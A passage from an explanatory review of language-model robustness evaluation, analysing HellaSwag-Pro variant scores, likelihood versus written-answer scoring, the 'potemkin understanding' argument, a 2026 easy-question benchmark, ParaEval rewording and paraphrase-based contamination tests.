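| GPT-4o, English | 88.6 | 70.2 | 18.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Chinese | 95.4 | 80.2 | 15.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, English | 72.0 | 47.8 | 24.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Chinese | 70.9 | 54.8 | 16.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, English | 72.5 | 41.3 | 31.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, Chinese | 65.8 | 48.6 | 17.1 | 32.7 |
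| People, English | 95.6 | 96.0 | −0.5 | 90.0 |
| People, Chinese | 96.4 | 97.8 | −1.4 | 92.0 |

The commercial models did better than the two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, on all four measures. But the comparison is uneven, because the commercial models wrote out their answers, while a program scored the open ones by likelihood.

The human figures come from three crowd workers, who answered only 25 originals per language, along with their variants. An accuracy of 96 percent on 75 answers has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 75), or about 2.3 points, so people might lose or gain a few points on the variants, but they clearly don't lose 18. Some of the high human accuracy is due to annotators having already discarded variants without a single clear answer.

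Of the 29 models, 27 lost more in English than in Chinese, including every model that Li and colleagues class as English, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The two exceptions are small Chinese models. This counts against Li and colleagues' conclusion that models are most robust in the language on which they were well trained. The difference more likely comes from how the questions were made. Qwen-Max wrote both the Chinese originals and their variants, but the English originals came from video captions and WikiHow, so the English variants differed from their originals in author as well as task.

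Larger models' scores were no more stable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average loss rose from 13.4 points for the smallest model to 20.2 for the largest, but the smallest started from a lower score. As a share of the original score above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the loss was 45 percent for the smallest (13.4 ÷ 30.1) and 43 percent for the largest (20.2 ÷ 46.4).

### Which variants are hard

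Li and colleagues found problem restatement, causal inference and sentence ordering the easiest types. Reverse conversion and critical testing were harder, and each contributed about a tenth of the total loss. Scenario refinement and negative transformation were the hardest and together made up more than half of the loss for almost every model. The scores of Qwen2.5-72B show how uneven the types are:

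| Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 72 | 71 |
| Problem restatement | 86 | 69 |
| Sentence ordering | 71 | 92 |
| Causal inference | 67 | 67 |
| Critical testing | 43 | 39 |
| Scenario refinement | 34 | 44 |
| Reverse conversion | 30 | 65 |
| Negative transformation | 5 | 8 |

The 5 percent for negative transformation is so far below guessing that it points to a problem with the scoring.

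Restatement raised the English score by 14 points, although Li and colleagues had expected it to make the right ending harder to find. The Qwen2.5, DeepSeek and Yi models all gained between 10 and 18 points. Qwen-Max left the three wrong endings unchanged, and in English those are the odd machine-written ones from 2019, so the right ending may have become the only well-written one. In Chinese, where Qwen-Max had also written the original endings, restatement lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score by about two points.

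This gain also makes the average loss smaller than the loss on the changed-form variants alone. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 42 percent on the six English types other than restatement, a loss of 30 points, compared with 24 points across all seven.

Sentence ordering shows how much a score can depend on the form of the question. DeepSeek-67B, another open model, got 71 percent of the English originals and 85 percent of the restatements right, almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B. On sentence ordering, it got 37 percent and Qwen2.5-72B got 71. Qwen2.5-72B probably handles options that look like "2-1-3" better, since the two models seem to know equally well how scenes continue and are unlikely to differ by 34 points in knowing what order things happen in.

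### Does a right answer carry over?

If a variant tests the same knowledge as its original, a model should do much better on the variants of questions it got right than on the variants of questions it got wrong. The published measures are enough to compare the two:

- Variants right when the original was right = CRA ÷ OA
- Variants right when the original was wrong = (ARA − CRA) ÷ (100 − OA)

For GPT-4o in English, 63.06 ÷ 88.63 gives 71 percent, and (70.17 − 63.06) ÷ (100 − 88.63) gives 63 percent. The same calculation for six models in English yields:

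| Model | OA × ARA (%) | CRA (%) | Variants right, original right (%) | Variants right, original wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 63.1 | 71 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 57.2 | 67 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.3 | 58.3 | 66 | 20 |
| Qwen-Max | 54.8 | 59.7 | 68 | 24 |

For the top four models, CRA is within about a point of OA × ARA, the value expected if success on the original question and success on the variant were independent. All four are also far above the 6.25 percent expected from guessing, so a CRA well above chance doesn't mean that a model is more likely to get the variant right when it gets the original right.

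GPT-4o missed about 91 of the 800 English originals but still answered 63 percent of the variants of those missed questions correctly. If it had missed the originals because it didn't know how the scenes work, it should have done much worse on their variants. Li and colleagues, however, take the failures on variants as evidence that models lack a true understanding of common sense.

Some of the 91 questions are probably flawed, since Chizhov and colleagues' annotating model found more than one acceptable ending in 8 percent of HellaSwag questions. A model can miss a flawed question despite having the knowledge it was meant to test, and then do as well as usual on the variants. The commercial models also sampled their answers with some randomness, which further weakens the link between a model's result on a question and its results on the variants.

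The average over the seven types may also hide opposite effects. Every type uses the same originals, so the overall covariance between original and variant is the plain average of the seven types' covariances. The covariance should be positive for restatement, but it could well be negative for scenario refinement and negative transformation, because the ending that was right in the original is now a wrong option. A model that strongly favors the usual ending gets the original right and the variant wrong. The overall covariance can therefore be near zero even if knowledge carries over well to some types.

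A covariance near zero has two possible explanations. The model may have memorised the phrasing of many originals without the knowledge behind them, so it falls back on partial knowledge and luck when that phrasing is gone. Or it may know how nearly all of the scenes work but be bad at certain kinds of question. To tell these apart, one would check which variants fail together. The seven variants of one scene should tend to fail as a group if the knowledge is missing, whereas failures should cluster by question type across scenes if the form of the question is the problem.

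The published scores by type favour the second story, at least for the open models. Across the seven English types, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B has a mean of 0.48 and a variance of 0.068. The total variance of its right and wrong answers is 0.48 × 0.52, or 0.25, so the type of variant accounts for 27 percent of it. Without negative transformation the share is still 17 percent. Success on the original accounts for almost nothing:

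- Covariance: 0.3512 − 0.72 × 0.4775 = 0.0074
- Correlation: 0.0074 ÷ √(0.72 × 0.28 × 0.4775 × 0.5225) = 0.033
- Share of variance: 0.033² = 0.1 percent

This is still a weakness in the models. People who know what happens at a barbell can also tell what won't happen there, and people who rely on a model will ask it questions in many forms. But the weakness is in using knowledge, so GPT-4o's 18-point loss doesn't mean that it never learned 18 percent of common sense.

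Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-Max are exceptions to this pattern. In English, they got about two thirds of the variants right when they had answered the original correctly, but only 20 to 24 percent when they had answered it wrong, which is no better than guessing. Missing knowledge would produce such a gap, but it is hard to see why it would do so only in English. In Chinese, the same two models did slightly better on variants when they had answered the original wrong than when they had answered it correctly. The English gap could also appear if the models refused to answer questions about some of the scenes, or if the program failed to read their replies.

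Some of the CRA figures are also doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.6 percent of originals and 19.9 percent of variants wrong in Chinese, so at most 24.5 percent of pairs can contain a wrong answer. Its CRA must then be at least 75.5 percent, but the published figure is 75.0. The human CRA is about two points below its minimum in both languages. The published human accuracies of 95.6 and 96.4 percent are puzzling too, because three people answering 25 originals each can average 94.7, 96.0 or 97.3 percent, but nothing in between. These errors are small compared with the losses on variants, but about as large as the differences between CRA and OA × ARA in the top four rows.

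### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that failing to use a piece of knowledge shows that a model never understood it. In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and admits this when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no person would give this combination of answers.

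The argument concerns concepts, such as the haiku, rather than single facts, such as Lincoln's year of birth. It starts from the idea that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, so a handful of good questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and also write incorrect haikus.

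In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant text. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every keystone question in S correctly must have the correct interpretation, f\*. A language model may have an interpretation outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, in which case it can answer every question in S correctly and still differ from f\* on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted fronts supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

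To measure it, they used definitions as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- Classification: decide whether an example fits the concept, such as whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy.
- Generation: write an example under given constraints, such as a game in which one particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
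- Editing: change an example so that it does or doesn't fit, such as by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gives 50 percent, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 stands for guessing. Their overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27 percent of the answers were wrong. With the doubling undone, the results are:

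| Model | Wrong in classification (%) | Wrong in generation (%) | Wrong in editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

GPT-4o made errors in classification about as often as it did on the English variants in HellaSwag-Pro whose original questions it had answered correctly (29 percent). The tests have little else in common, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

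The argument depends on whether people who can define these concepts would do better on the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they did not test people. For some tasks, it is unclear how accurate people would be. Behavioural scientists labelled the Reddit posts, and an ordinary reader with a perfect definition of the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with their labels fairly often. Students also recite definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition seems to be weak evidence of understanding even for people.

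Mancoridis and colleagues also raise this last point, using the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula. They therefore required the model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and then checked whether it answered ten further questions about the concept correctly. Adding the classifications improved the results only modestly. However, getting all ten questions right is hard, since a model with 95 percent accuracy on each question would do so only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

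The tasks also require skills beyond understanding the concept. A person can fully understand what a haiku is and still miscount a syllable, and rhymes and syllables may be especially hard for a language model, which processes tokens rather than sounds. Under the formal definition, a single such mistake makes f differ from f\*. This standard for understanding is so strict that most people would fail it for many concepts they use every day.

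Also, about 211 of the 224 definitions were correct, which leaves only about 13 wrong ones for comparison, too few to show whether models use a concept better when they can define it. The published rates can't rule out that defining a concept correctly predicts using it correctly as poorly as answering an original question correctly predicts answering its variants correctly.

A second experiment tested whether the models contradict themselves. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. The judgement differed from what the model had tried to write 11 percent of the time on average, 32 percent for GPT-4o and 1.5 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That may be true of GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2 percent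 of the time and still got half of the edits wrong, so inconsistency can't fully explain the errors.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test from MMLU. After answering a question correctly, a model had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. It also had to write and grade slightly wrong answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31 percent of the time. Doubling this gives 0.62, which they call a lower bound on the potemkin rate because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the figure counts grading mistakes too, so it is not a lower bound on how often the answers are wrong. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

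### Current models on very easy questions

These results all come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. The closest evidence for current models is a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

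The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three versions that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Changing the objects or layout can change the answer, so a family tests one skill rather than one fact.

The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model answers all four prompts correctly in each of four tries. A single mistake in the 16 answers fails the whole family, so this score is much stricter than CRA. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of individual answers right, but their family scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8. All five solved every family at least once.

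OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 percent on single answers and 92.4 percent on families. The family score was 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6 percent for the weakest of the 18 models. With 136 families, a score of 92.4 percent has a standard error of √(0.924 × 0.076 ÷ 136), or 2.3 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

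Scores are bound to drop when 16 answers have to be right instead of one, and the drop that Kelly and colleagues stress is smaller than randomly scattered mistakes would produce. If Astra's mistakes were scattered that way, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92 percent because its mistakes cluster. The 2.2 percent of answers it got wrong fall into roughly 7.6 percent of families, so it was wrong about 29 percent of the time within those families (2.2 ÷ 7.6). In the other families, it was reliable across repeated tries and versions of the prompt.

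This is the reverse of the pattern in HellaSwag-Pro, where a right answer on one variant barely predicted a right answer on another. The difference makes sense because the four prompts in a family set the same task, and each gets several tries. A model that can't follow a path through a picture, for example, will fail at all four pictures. The variants in HellaSwag-Pro set seven different tasks.

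Most of the failures on Humanity's First Exam have little to do with knowledge. Of its 136 families, 79 contain images, and visual mistakes accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions and paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The text prompts include arithmetic, rule-following with symbols and instructions to avoid certain words or formats. Only four families test common sense and basic physics, and two test cause and effect, so very little of the exam resembles HellaSwag.

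Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to an ordinary reader. The scores therefore measure how models do on easy questions that a recent model had gotten wrong, and they would surely be higher on easy questions picked at random.

By contrast, the selection favored people, because every seed prompt in the final set had a right answer from at least three of four human raters. The raters still averaged only 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the 96 to 98 percent of the top five models. This comparison covers only single answers. A fair test of human reliability would require people to answer all four prompts in a family, several times each.

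## How much of the loss comes from the way answers are scored?

For open models on HellaSwag-Pro, probably more than half of the loss on changed-form variants comes from likelihood scoring and prompts without worked examples. The same models answer far more variants correctly when they can read the options, reason in writing and see a few solved questions first. GPT-4o and the other commercial models always wrote out their answers, so likelihood scoring can't explain their losses.

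### Where the 9 percent comes from

The best-known figure about variants is an accuracy of 9 percent on negative transformation, the type that asks what the lady at the barbell will not do. According to *SAGE*, GPT-4o falls from about 90 percent on the original questions to 9 percent on the negated ones. *SAGE* cites *HellaSwag-Pro*, but that paper gives 9.01 percent as the average over the models it tested. Its tables break accuracy down by type only for open models, and its text gives no figure for GPT-4o on negation either.

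GPT-4o's overall scores make a score of 9 percent on negation unlikely. It got 82.0 percent of all Chinese variants right. With only 9 percent on negation, it would have needed to average 94.1 percent on the other six types ((7 × 81.97 − 9) ÷ 6), which is more than the 91.4 percent it scored on the original questions. In English the same calculation gives 80.4 percent, which is possible but high for a set that includes scenario refinement and critical testing.

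The average also combines open and commercial models, which score very differently. The 37 open models, including 12 trained to follow instructions, average about 6.4 percent on negation. If the 9.01 percent covers all 41 models, the four commercial ones must average about 33 percent ((41 × 9.01 − 37 × 6.4) ÷ 4). If it covers only the 29 models in the main comparison, they average about 25 percent. Either would be a poor result, but much less severe than a fall from 90 to 9.

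### Why "not" hardly matters to likelihood scoring

Under likelihood scoring, open models got between 4 and 8 percent of the English negations right, where guessing would give 25 percent. Larger models did no better. Qwen2.5 scored 7 percent with half a billion parameters and 5 percent with 72 billion. The versions trained to follow instructions scored 5 to 7 percent. Results this uniform strengthen the suspicion that the scoring is at fault.

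The question asks which statement is true, but the program measures which words are likely to come next. After "The lady will not", a writer is much more likely to mention lifting the barbell than landing in her own arms, because people mostly deny things that someone might have expected. Let s be the scene, n the event that the sentence is negative, and a and b two possible actions. By Bayes' rule,

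P(a | s, n) ÷ P(b | s, n) = [P(a | s) ÷ P(b | s)] × [P(n | s, a) ÷ P(n | s, b)].

Suppose writers describing this scene mention lifting 1,000 times as often as landing in one's own arms, and that 2 percent of the mentions of lifting are negative. Even if every mention of landing in one's own arms were negative, lifting would be 20 times as likely after "will not" (1,000 × 0.02 ÷ 1). A model that predicted text perfectly would therefore choose lifting and get the question wrong, despite knowing what people do with barbells.

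### What happens when the models write their answers

Li and colleagues also ran the open models with eight prompts for written reasoning, in English or Chinese, with or without three worked examples. Half of these prompts include an instruction to translate the question first. For the English variants, the table compares likelihood scoring with English reasoning after three examples. The last column gives the average published score of the 25 open models in the main comparison.

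| Type | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | DeepSeek-67B (%) | Mean of 25 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative transformation | 5 → 78 | 5 → 80 | 5 → 88 | 5 → 65 |
| Sentence ordering | 56 → 81 | 71 → 81 | 37 → 88 | 41 → 77 |
| Causal inference | 64 → 88 | 67 → 91 | 57 → 92 | 57 → 84 |
| Reverse conversion | 27 → 54 | 30 → 67 | 25 → 53 | 31 → 49 |
| Scenario refinement | 33 → 54 | 34 → 58 | 34 → 49 | 34 → 48 |
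| Critical testing | 41 → 50 | 43 → 59 | 42 → 39 | 40 → 41 |
| Problem restatement | 82 → 84 | 86 → 92 | 85 → 85 | 79 → 72 |

Negation goes from by far the hardest type to one of the easier ones. Scores on sentence ordering also rise steeply, and DeepSeek-67B moves from 34 points behind Qwen2.5-72B on that type to 7 points ahead.

The commercial models' apparent lead also disappears. Over all seven types, Qwen2.5-72B rises from 48 to 75 percent and DeepSeek-67B from 41 to 71, while GPT-4o scored 70 percent with the simplest prompt. GPT-4o was given no examples, so the open models aren't necessarily better, but the published 22-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B doesn't show which of them has more knowledge.

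Scores on scenario refinement stay near 50 percent in English. The average for critical testing also hardly changes, but some models' scores change a lot. Under likelihood scoring, every model got between 33 and 43 percent, perhaps because "None of the above four options are suitable" reads smoothly whatever comes before it. With reasoning, the scores range from 15 to 63 percent, and within the Qwen2.5 family they rise from 29 percent for the smallest model to 59 percent for the largest. So the scores with reasoning may well measure how readily a model rejects all the options, which the likelihood scores probably didn't.

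Scenario refinement scores recover more in Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B's score rises from 44 to 74 percent when it reasons in Chinese after three examples, and its critical testing score rises from 39 to 62 percent. These two question types remain its weakest in both languages, so they are the most likely to reveal a real difficulty in using knowledge or to contain faulty questions.

Restatement lowers the scores of many of the weaker models instead. DeepSeek-7B drops from 81 to 53 percent and Mistral-7B from 82 to 63. Generation scoring can therefore hide knowledge too, since these models evidently favour the right ending when endings are compared by probability but sometimes fail to choose it when they have to reason their way to a letter.

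### Reasoning or examples?

The jump from 5 to 80 percent combines several changes. The model sees the options, writes an answer, reasons before answering and has three solved questions to imitate. Li and colleagues didn't test examples without reasoning, so nobody can tell from their results how much the reasoning contributes. They did test reasoning without examples:

| Model | Negation: likelihood | Negation: reasoning, no examples | Negation: reasoning, 3 examples | Restatement: likelihood | Restatement: reasoning, no examples | Restatement: reasoning, 3 examples |
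|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 44% | 80% | 86% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 77% | 86% | 64% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 5% | 1% | 88% | 85% | 11% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 2% | 84% | 82% | 19% | 63% |

All four are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no separate training in following instructions. DeepSeek-67B can't have forgotten how 74 percent of the scenes go on. More likely it rambled, or never gave its answer in the form that the program looks for. Across 24 of the 25 models, accuracy on all English variants averaged about 37 percent with reasoning alone, below the 41 percent of likelihood scoring. (The published results for the other model, InternLM2.5-7B, repeat its scores with examples.)

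Without examples, Llama 3 70B got 64 percent of the restatements and 78 percent of the causal questions right, so the program could read most of its answers, but it got only 4 percent of the negations. Likelihood scoring doesn't explain that low score. The model seems to have treated the unfinished sentence as something to complete sensibly, and three examples were enough to correct that. Whether this counts as a failure of the model or of the prompt is partly a matter of judgment, but the cause clearly isn't a lack of knowledge about barbells.

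Including examples in the prompt doesn't always fix the format of a model's answers. With three examples, Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from Mistral, got 72 percent of the English variants right when it reasoned in English, but 1 percent when the prompt told it to translate into Chinese first.

### The position of the right answer

Part of the recovery may come from the order of the options. Order can matter only when the prompt lists the options together, which the cloze formulation doesn't do. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that models prefer certain option letters, such as "A", and Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that changes such as reordering the options make leaderboard rankings unstable.

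The instructions for building HellaSwag-Pro put the right option first in four types: negative transformation, sentence ordering, causal inference and reverse conversion. In restatement and scenario refinement the right option can be anywhere, and in critical testing it is the added fifth option. The four types with the right option first also gained the most from written answers, by 18 to 60 points on average. The other three changed by 14, 1 and −7 points.

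A model that tends to choose "A" would produce this pattern if nobody shuffled the options before the test. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on the English ordering questions looks especially suspicious. Reasoning in Chinese after three examples, the model got 89 percent of them right, compared with 83 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version. The smaller model got only 35 percent of the restatements right.

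There is also evidence against a position effect. The small Qwen model answered only 43 percent of the reverse conversions correctly, though the right option should have come first in those too. The paper reprints a Chinese causal question whose answer is B, so at least some questions don't put the right option first. And a preference for "A" can't easily explain how Qwen2.5-72B gets 92 percent of the restatements right. Rerunning the test with shuffled options would show how much position contributes, and would take little work.

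### The wording of the options

Negation is an extreme case, but likelihood scoring can also mislead when the task stays the same. Janeiro and colleagues measured this by training pairs of models on the same content in different words. They used a language model to translate a large collection of educational English web text into Spanish, then trained one model on each version at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same settings and tokens of about the same average length. For a comparison within one language, they translated part of the Spanish text back into English and trained another 1-billion-parameter model on the result.

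If the tests measured only knowledge, each pair should score about the same. Standard likelihood scoring showed gaps of up to 4.4 points:

| Test | Model size | Other model trained on | Lead of the English model, standard scoring (points) | Lead with ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | Spanish | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3B | Spanish | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 8B | Spanish | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 8B | Spanish | 1.6 | 0.5 |
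| ARC-Easy | 1B | Spanish | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 1B | Back-translated English | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1B | Back-translated English | 4.4 | −1.3 |

ParaEval is their remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five other wordings of every option, right and wrong. The program scores each wording a⁽ʲ⁾ of option i and keeps the best:

score(i) = max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q).

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. Suppose the right option is "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", with a log-probability of −19, and the best wrong option has −12. The model gets the question wrong. If it gives −7 to "Streak test", a wording that the models in the study did prefer, and no wording of a wrong option does better than −10, ParaEval marks it right. (The numbers are invented.)

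Janeiro and colleagues take the maximum over the wordings because they want to find out whether a model knows a fact in any form, so one good wording is enough. When they averaged over the wordings instead, the gaps between English and Spanish on ARC grew to between 4 and 6 points. ParaEval is therefore suited to measuring what a model has learned, but it deliberately removes the sensitivity to wording that a robustness test is meant to detect.

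The comparison reasonably assumes that the paired models know the same things. However, three models that judged the translated training text rated it 4.5 out of 5 for meaning and 4.4 for completeness, so a little content may have been lost. The scoring formula also matters, because the results above use raw totals, which favour short options, and the prompt for the new wordings specifies a very short version of each option. When scores were divided by length, as in HellaSwag-Pro, a gap of 2.5 points remained on ARC-Easy after ParaEval.

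Changes to the prompt narrowed the smallest English model's lead more than ParaEval's new wordings did. On ARC-Easy, that model led by 5.3 points when the Spanish questions appeared between the English words "Question:" and "Answer:". Spanish labels cut the lead to 4.0 points, and five worked examples cut it to 1.8. ParaEval then removed the remaining 1.8 points. The models also tied, at 33 percent, when they had to write the answers themselves after five examples.

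Janeiro and colleagues also reworded only the right option and used its best-scoring wording. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 14 for the larger ones. They conclude that many supposed errors are mismatches of phrasing, but this test gives the right option more chances than the others. If all the scores were random, an option with six wordings would beat three options with one wording each 67 percent of the time (6 ÷ 9), compared with 25 percent if every option had one wording. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points, as one would expect when the wrong options get the extra chances. The comparison in which every option gets several wordings is much better evidence.

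The one-sided test helps explain why restatement raised the 25 open models' average English score under likelihood scoring from 66 to 79 percent. Rewording only the right ending can shift scores by that much without changing what a model knows.

ParaEval also affected many individual answers. On ARC-Easy, it changed 102 of the smallest English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but about one answer in ten depended on the wording of the options.

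If a program grades written answers by comparing them with a fixed list of accepted phrases, the score again depends on wording. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, the smallest English model led its Spanish counterpart by 6.1 points. Better prompts and a longer list of accepted answers reduced the gap to 4.4 points, and using language models as judges brought it below 2. Asking for the letter of a listed option avoids this problem, but the order of the options can then affect the score.

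### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Originals and variants need the same scoring method and prompt. Li and colleagues publish original accuracy only for the simplest prompt, so robust loss can't be calculated for the reasoning prompts. Subtracting a variant score with reasoning from an original score without it would mix the effect of changing the question with the effect of changing the prompt.

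Restatement can stand in for the missing originals because it sets the same task and was scored under every prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B in English, the gap between restatement and the average of the other six types is 44 points under likelihood scoring (86 − 42) and 19 with reasoning and examples (92 − 73). For DeepSeek-67B, it shrinks from 52 points (85 − 33) to 17 (85 − 68). More than half of the gap disappears for both models, although the order of the options may account for some of the reduction. The remaining gaps are about as large as GPT-4o's 18-point loss, which was also measured on written answers.

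The worked examples should match too. If the variants come with three solved negations, the originals should come with three solved originals, so that the task is clear in both sets. The right answer should appear equally often in each position, and both sets should have the same number of options, unlike in critical testing, which adds a fifth option. The same writer should produce or reword the right and wrong options together, so that style doesn't give the answer away.

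The scoring method can change a model's score as much as the question variants do. Janeiro and colleagues cite a comparison by Molfese and colleagues (2025) in which scores on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points depending on how the model's choice was extracted. Reporting both likelihood and generation scores would show where the method matters. For generation, counting unreadable replies separately from wrong answers would also help.

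## Why would a model that has learned a fact miss it in another wording?

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, and this seems to explain most of the errors that leading models make on questions about ordinary Wikipedia facts. It explains failures on reversed questions and rare facts much better than failures on plain paraphrases, which lower strong models' accuracy only slightly. Alternatively, a model may have memorised the test question instead of the fact, or it may have learned which answer usually follows a phrase and give that answer even when a different one is correct.

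| Explanation | What the model has learned | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The test question and its answer | Scores fall when published questions get a new wording, but new questions show no such loss |
| Failed recall | The fact, in a form that only some questions reach | Models fail most on rare facts and reversed questions, and do better with context, answer options or time to reason |
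| Association | Which answer usually follows a phrase | Models keep giving the same tempting wrong answer, above all where the usual answer is wrong |

### Contamination, and the tests that look for it

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists four ways test material can get into training data: as the question itself, a paraphrase of it, the document it was based on, or later discussion of the benchmark. It also discusses a distinction from earlier work between memorising a question and exploiting it. A model may have stored a test question without this changing its answer.

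Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of text that also appear in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted 13 shared words in a row as an overlap. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so researchers proposed using paraphrases instead. Rephrasing a question should remove any advantage a model gained by memorising its wording, but not the model's knowledge of the fact. *PaCoST* (2024) applies this idea by comparing a model's confidence on original and rephrased questions.

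*SPENCE* (2026), which covers tests of turning plain questions into database queries, offers two hypotheses. Either accuracy stays the same under paraphrasing, or it falls as the sentence structure moves away from the original, because of memorisation or leakage. The second hypothesis includes only one possible cause of the drop, but accuracy would also fall if unusual sentences were harder to understand. Navarro Carranza is more careful and attributes the drop on reworded science questions to memorisation or brittleness, without choosing between them.

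Researchers also take similar scores on original and rephrased problems as evidence that a model did not see the problems in training. *MathConstruct* (2025), a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, reports "minimal contamination" on this basis. One of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 4.0 points lower on the rephrased problems, with a margin of error of 3.6, but one such result among 12 could easily be chance.

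A little algebra shows why neither conclusion is safe. Suppose a clean version of the model would score c on the originals and c′ on the paraphrases, and contamination adds g points to the first score and g′ to the second. The drop that a researcher sees is

(c + g) − (c′ + g′) = (c − c′) + (g − g′).

The researcher wants to know g, but the drop in score also includes c − c′, the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and leaves out any part of the advantage that carries over to the paraphrases. For example, a model might score 60 percent on both sets without contamination. If contamination adds 20 points on the originals and 15 on the paraphrases, the score drops by only 5 points between them. If it adds 17 points on both, the score doesn't drop at all, even though it is 17 points too high.

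### How far the advantage carries over

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that what a model learns from one wording can carry over almost completely to another. They had a language model reword the MMLU test questions until a search for shared text no longer matched them to the originals, then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the reworded versions. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent. Training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options instead raised it to 80.9 percent. The model went through the questions 16 times, far more than would normally happen by accident, so these figures don't show the typical effect.

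Yang and colleagues trained models on paraphrases and tested them on the originals. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, where a model has seen the originals and is tested on paraphrases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They took ten open models in which three detection methods had found no contamination and fine-tuned them on the questions of five benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. The mild version used one pass through the test questions mixed with 20,000 other examples. The intensive version used three passes through the test questions alone.

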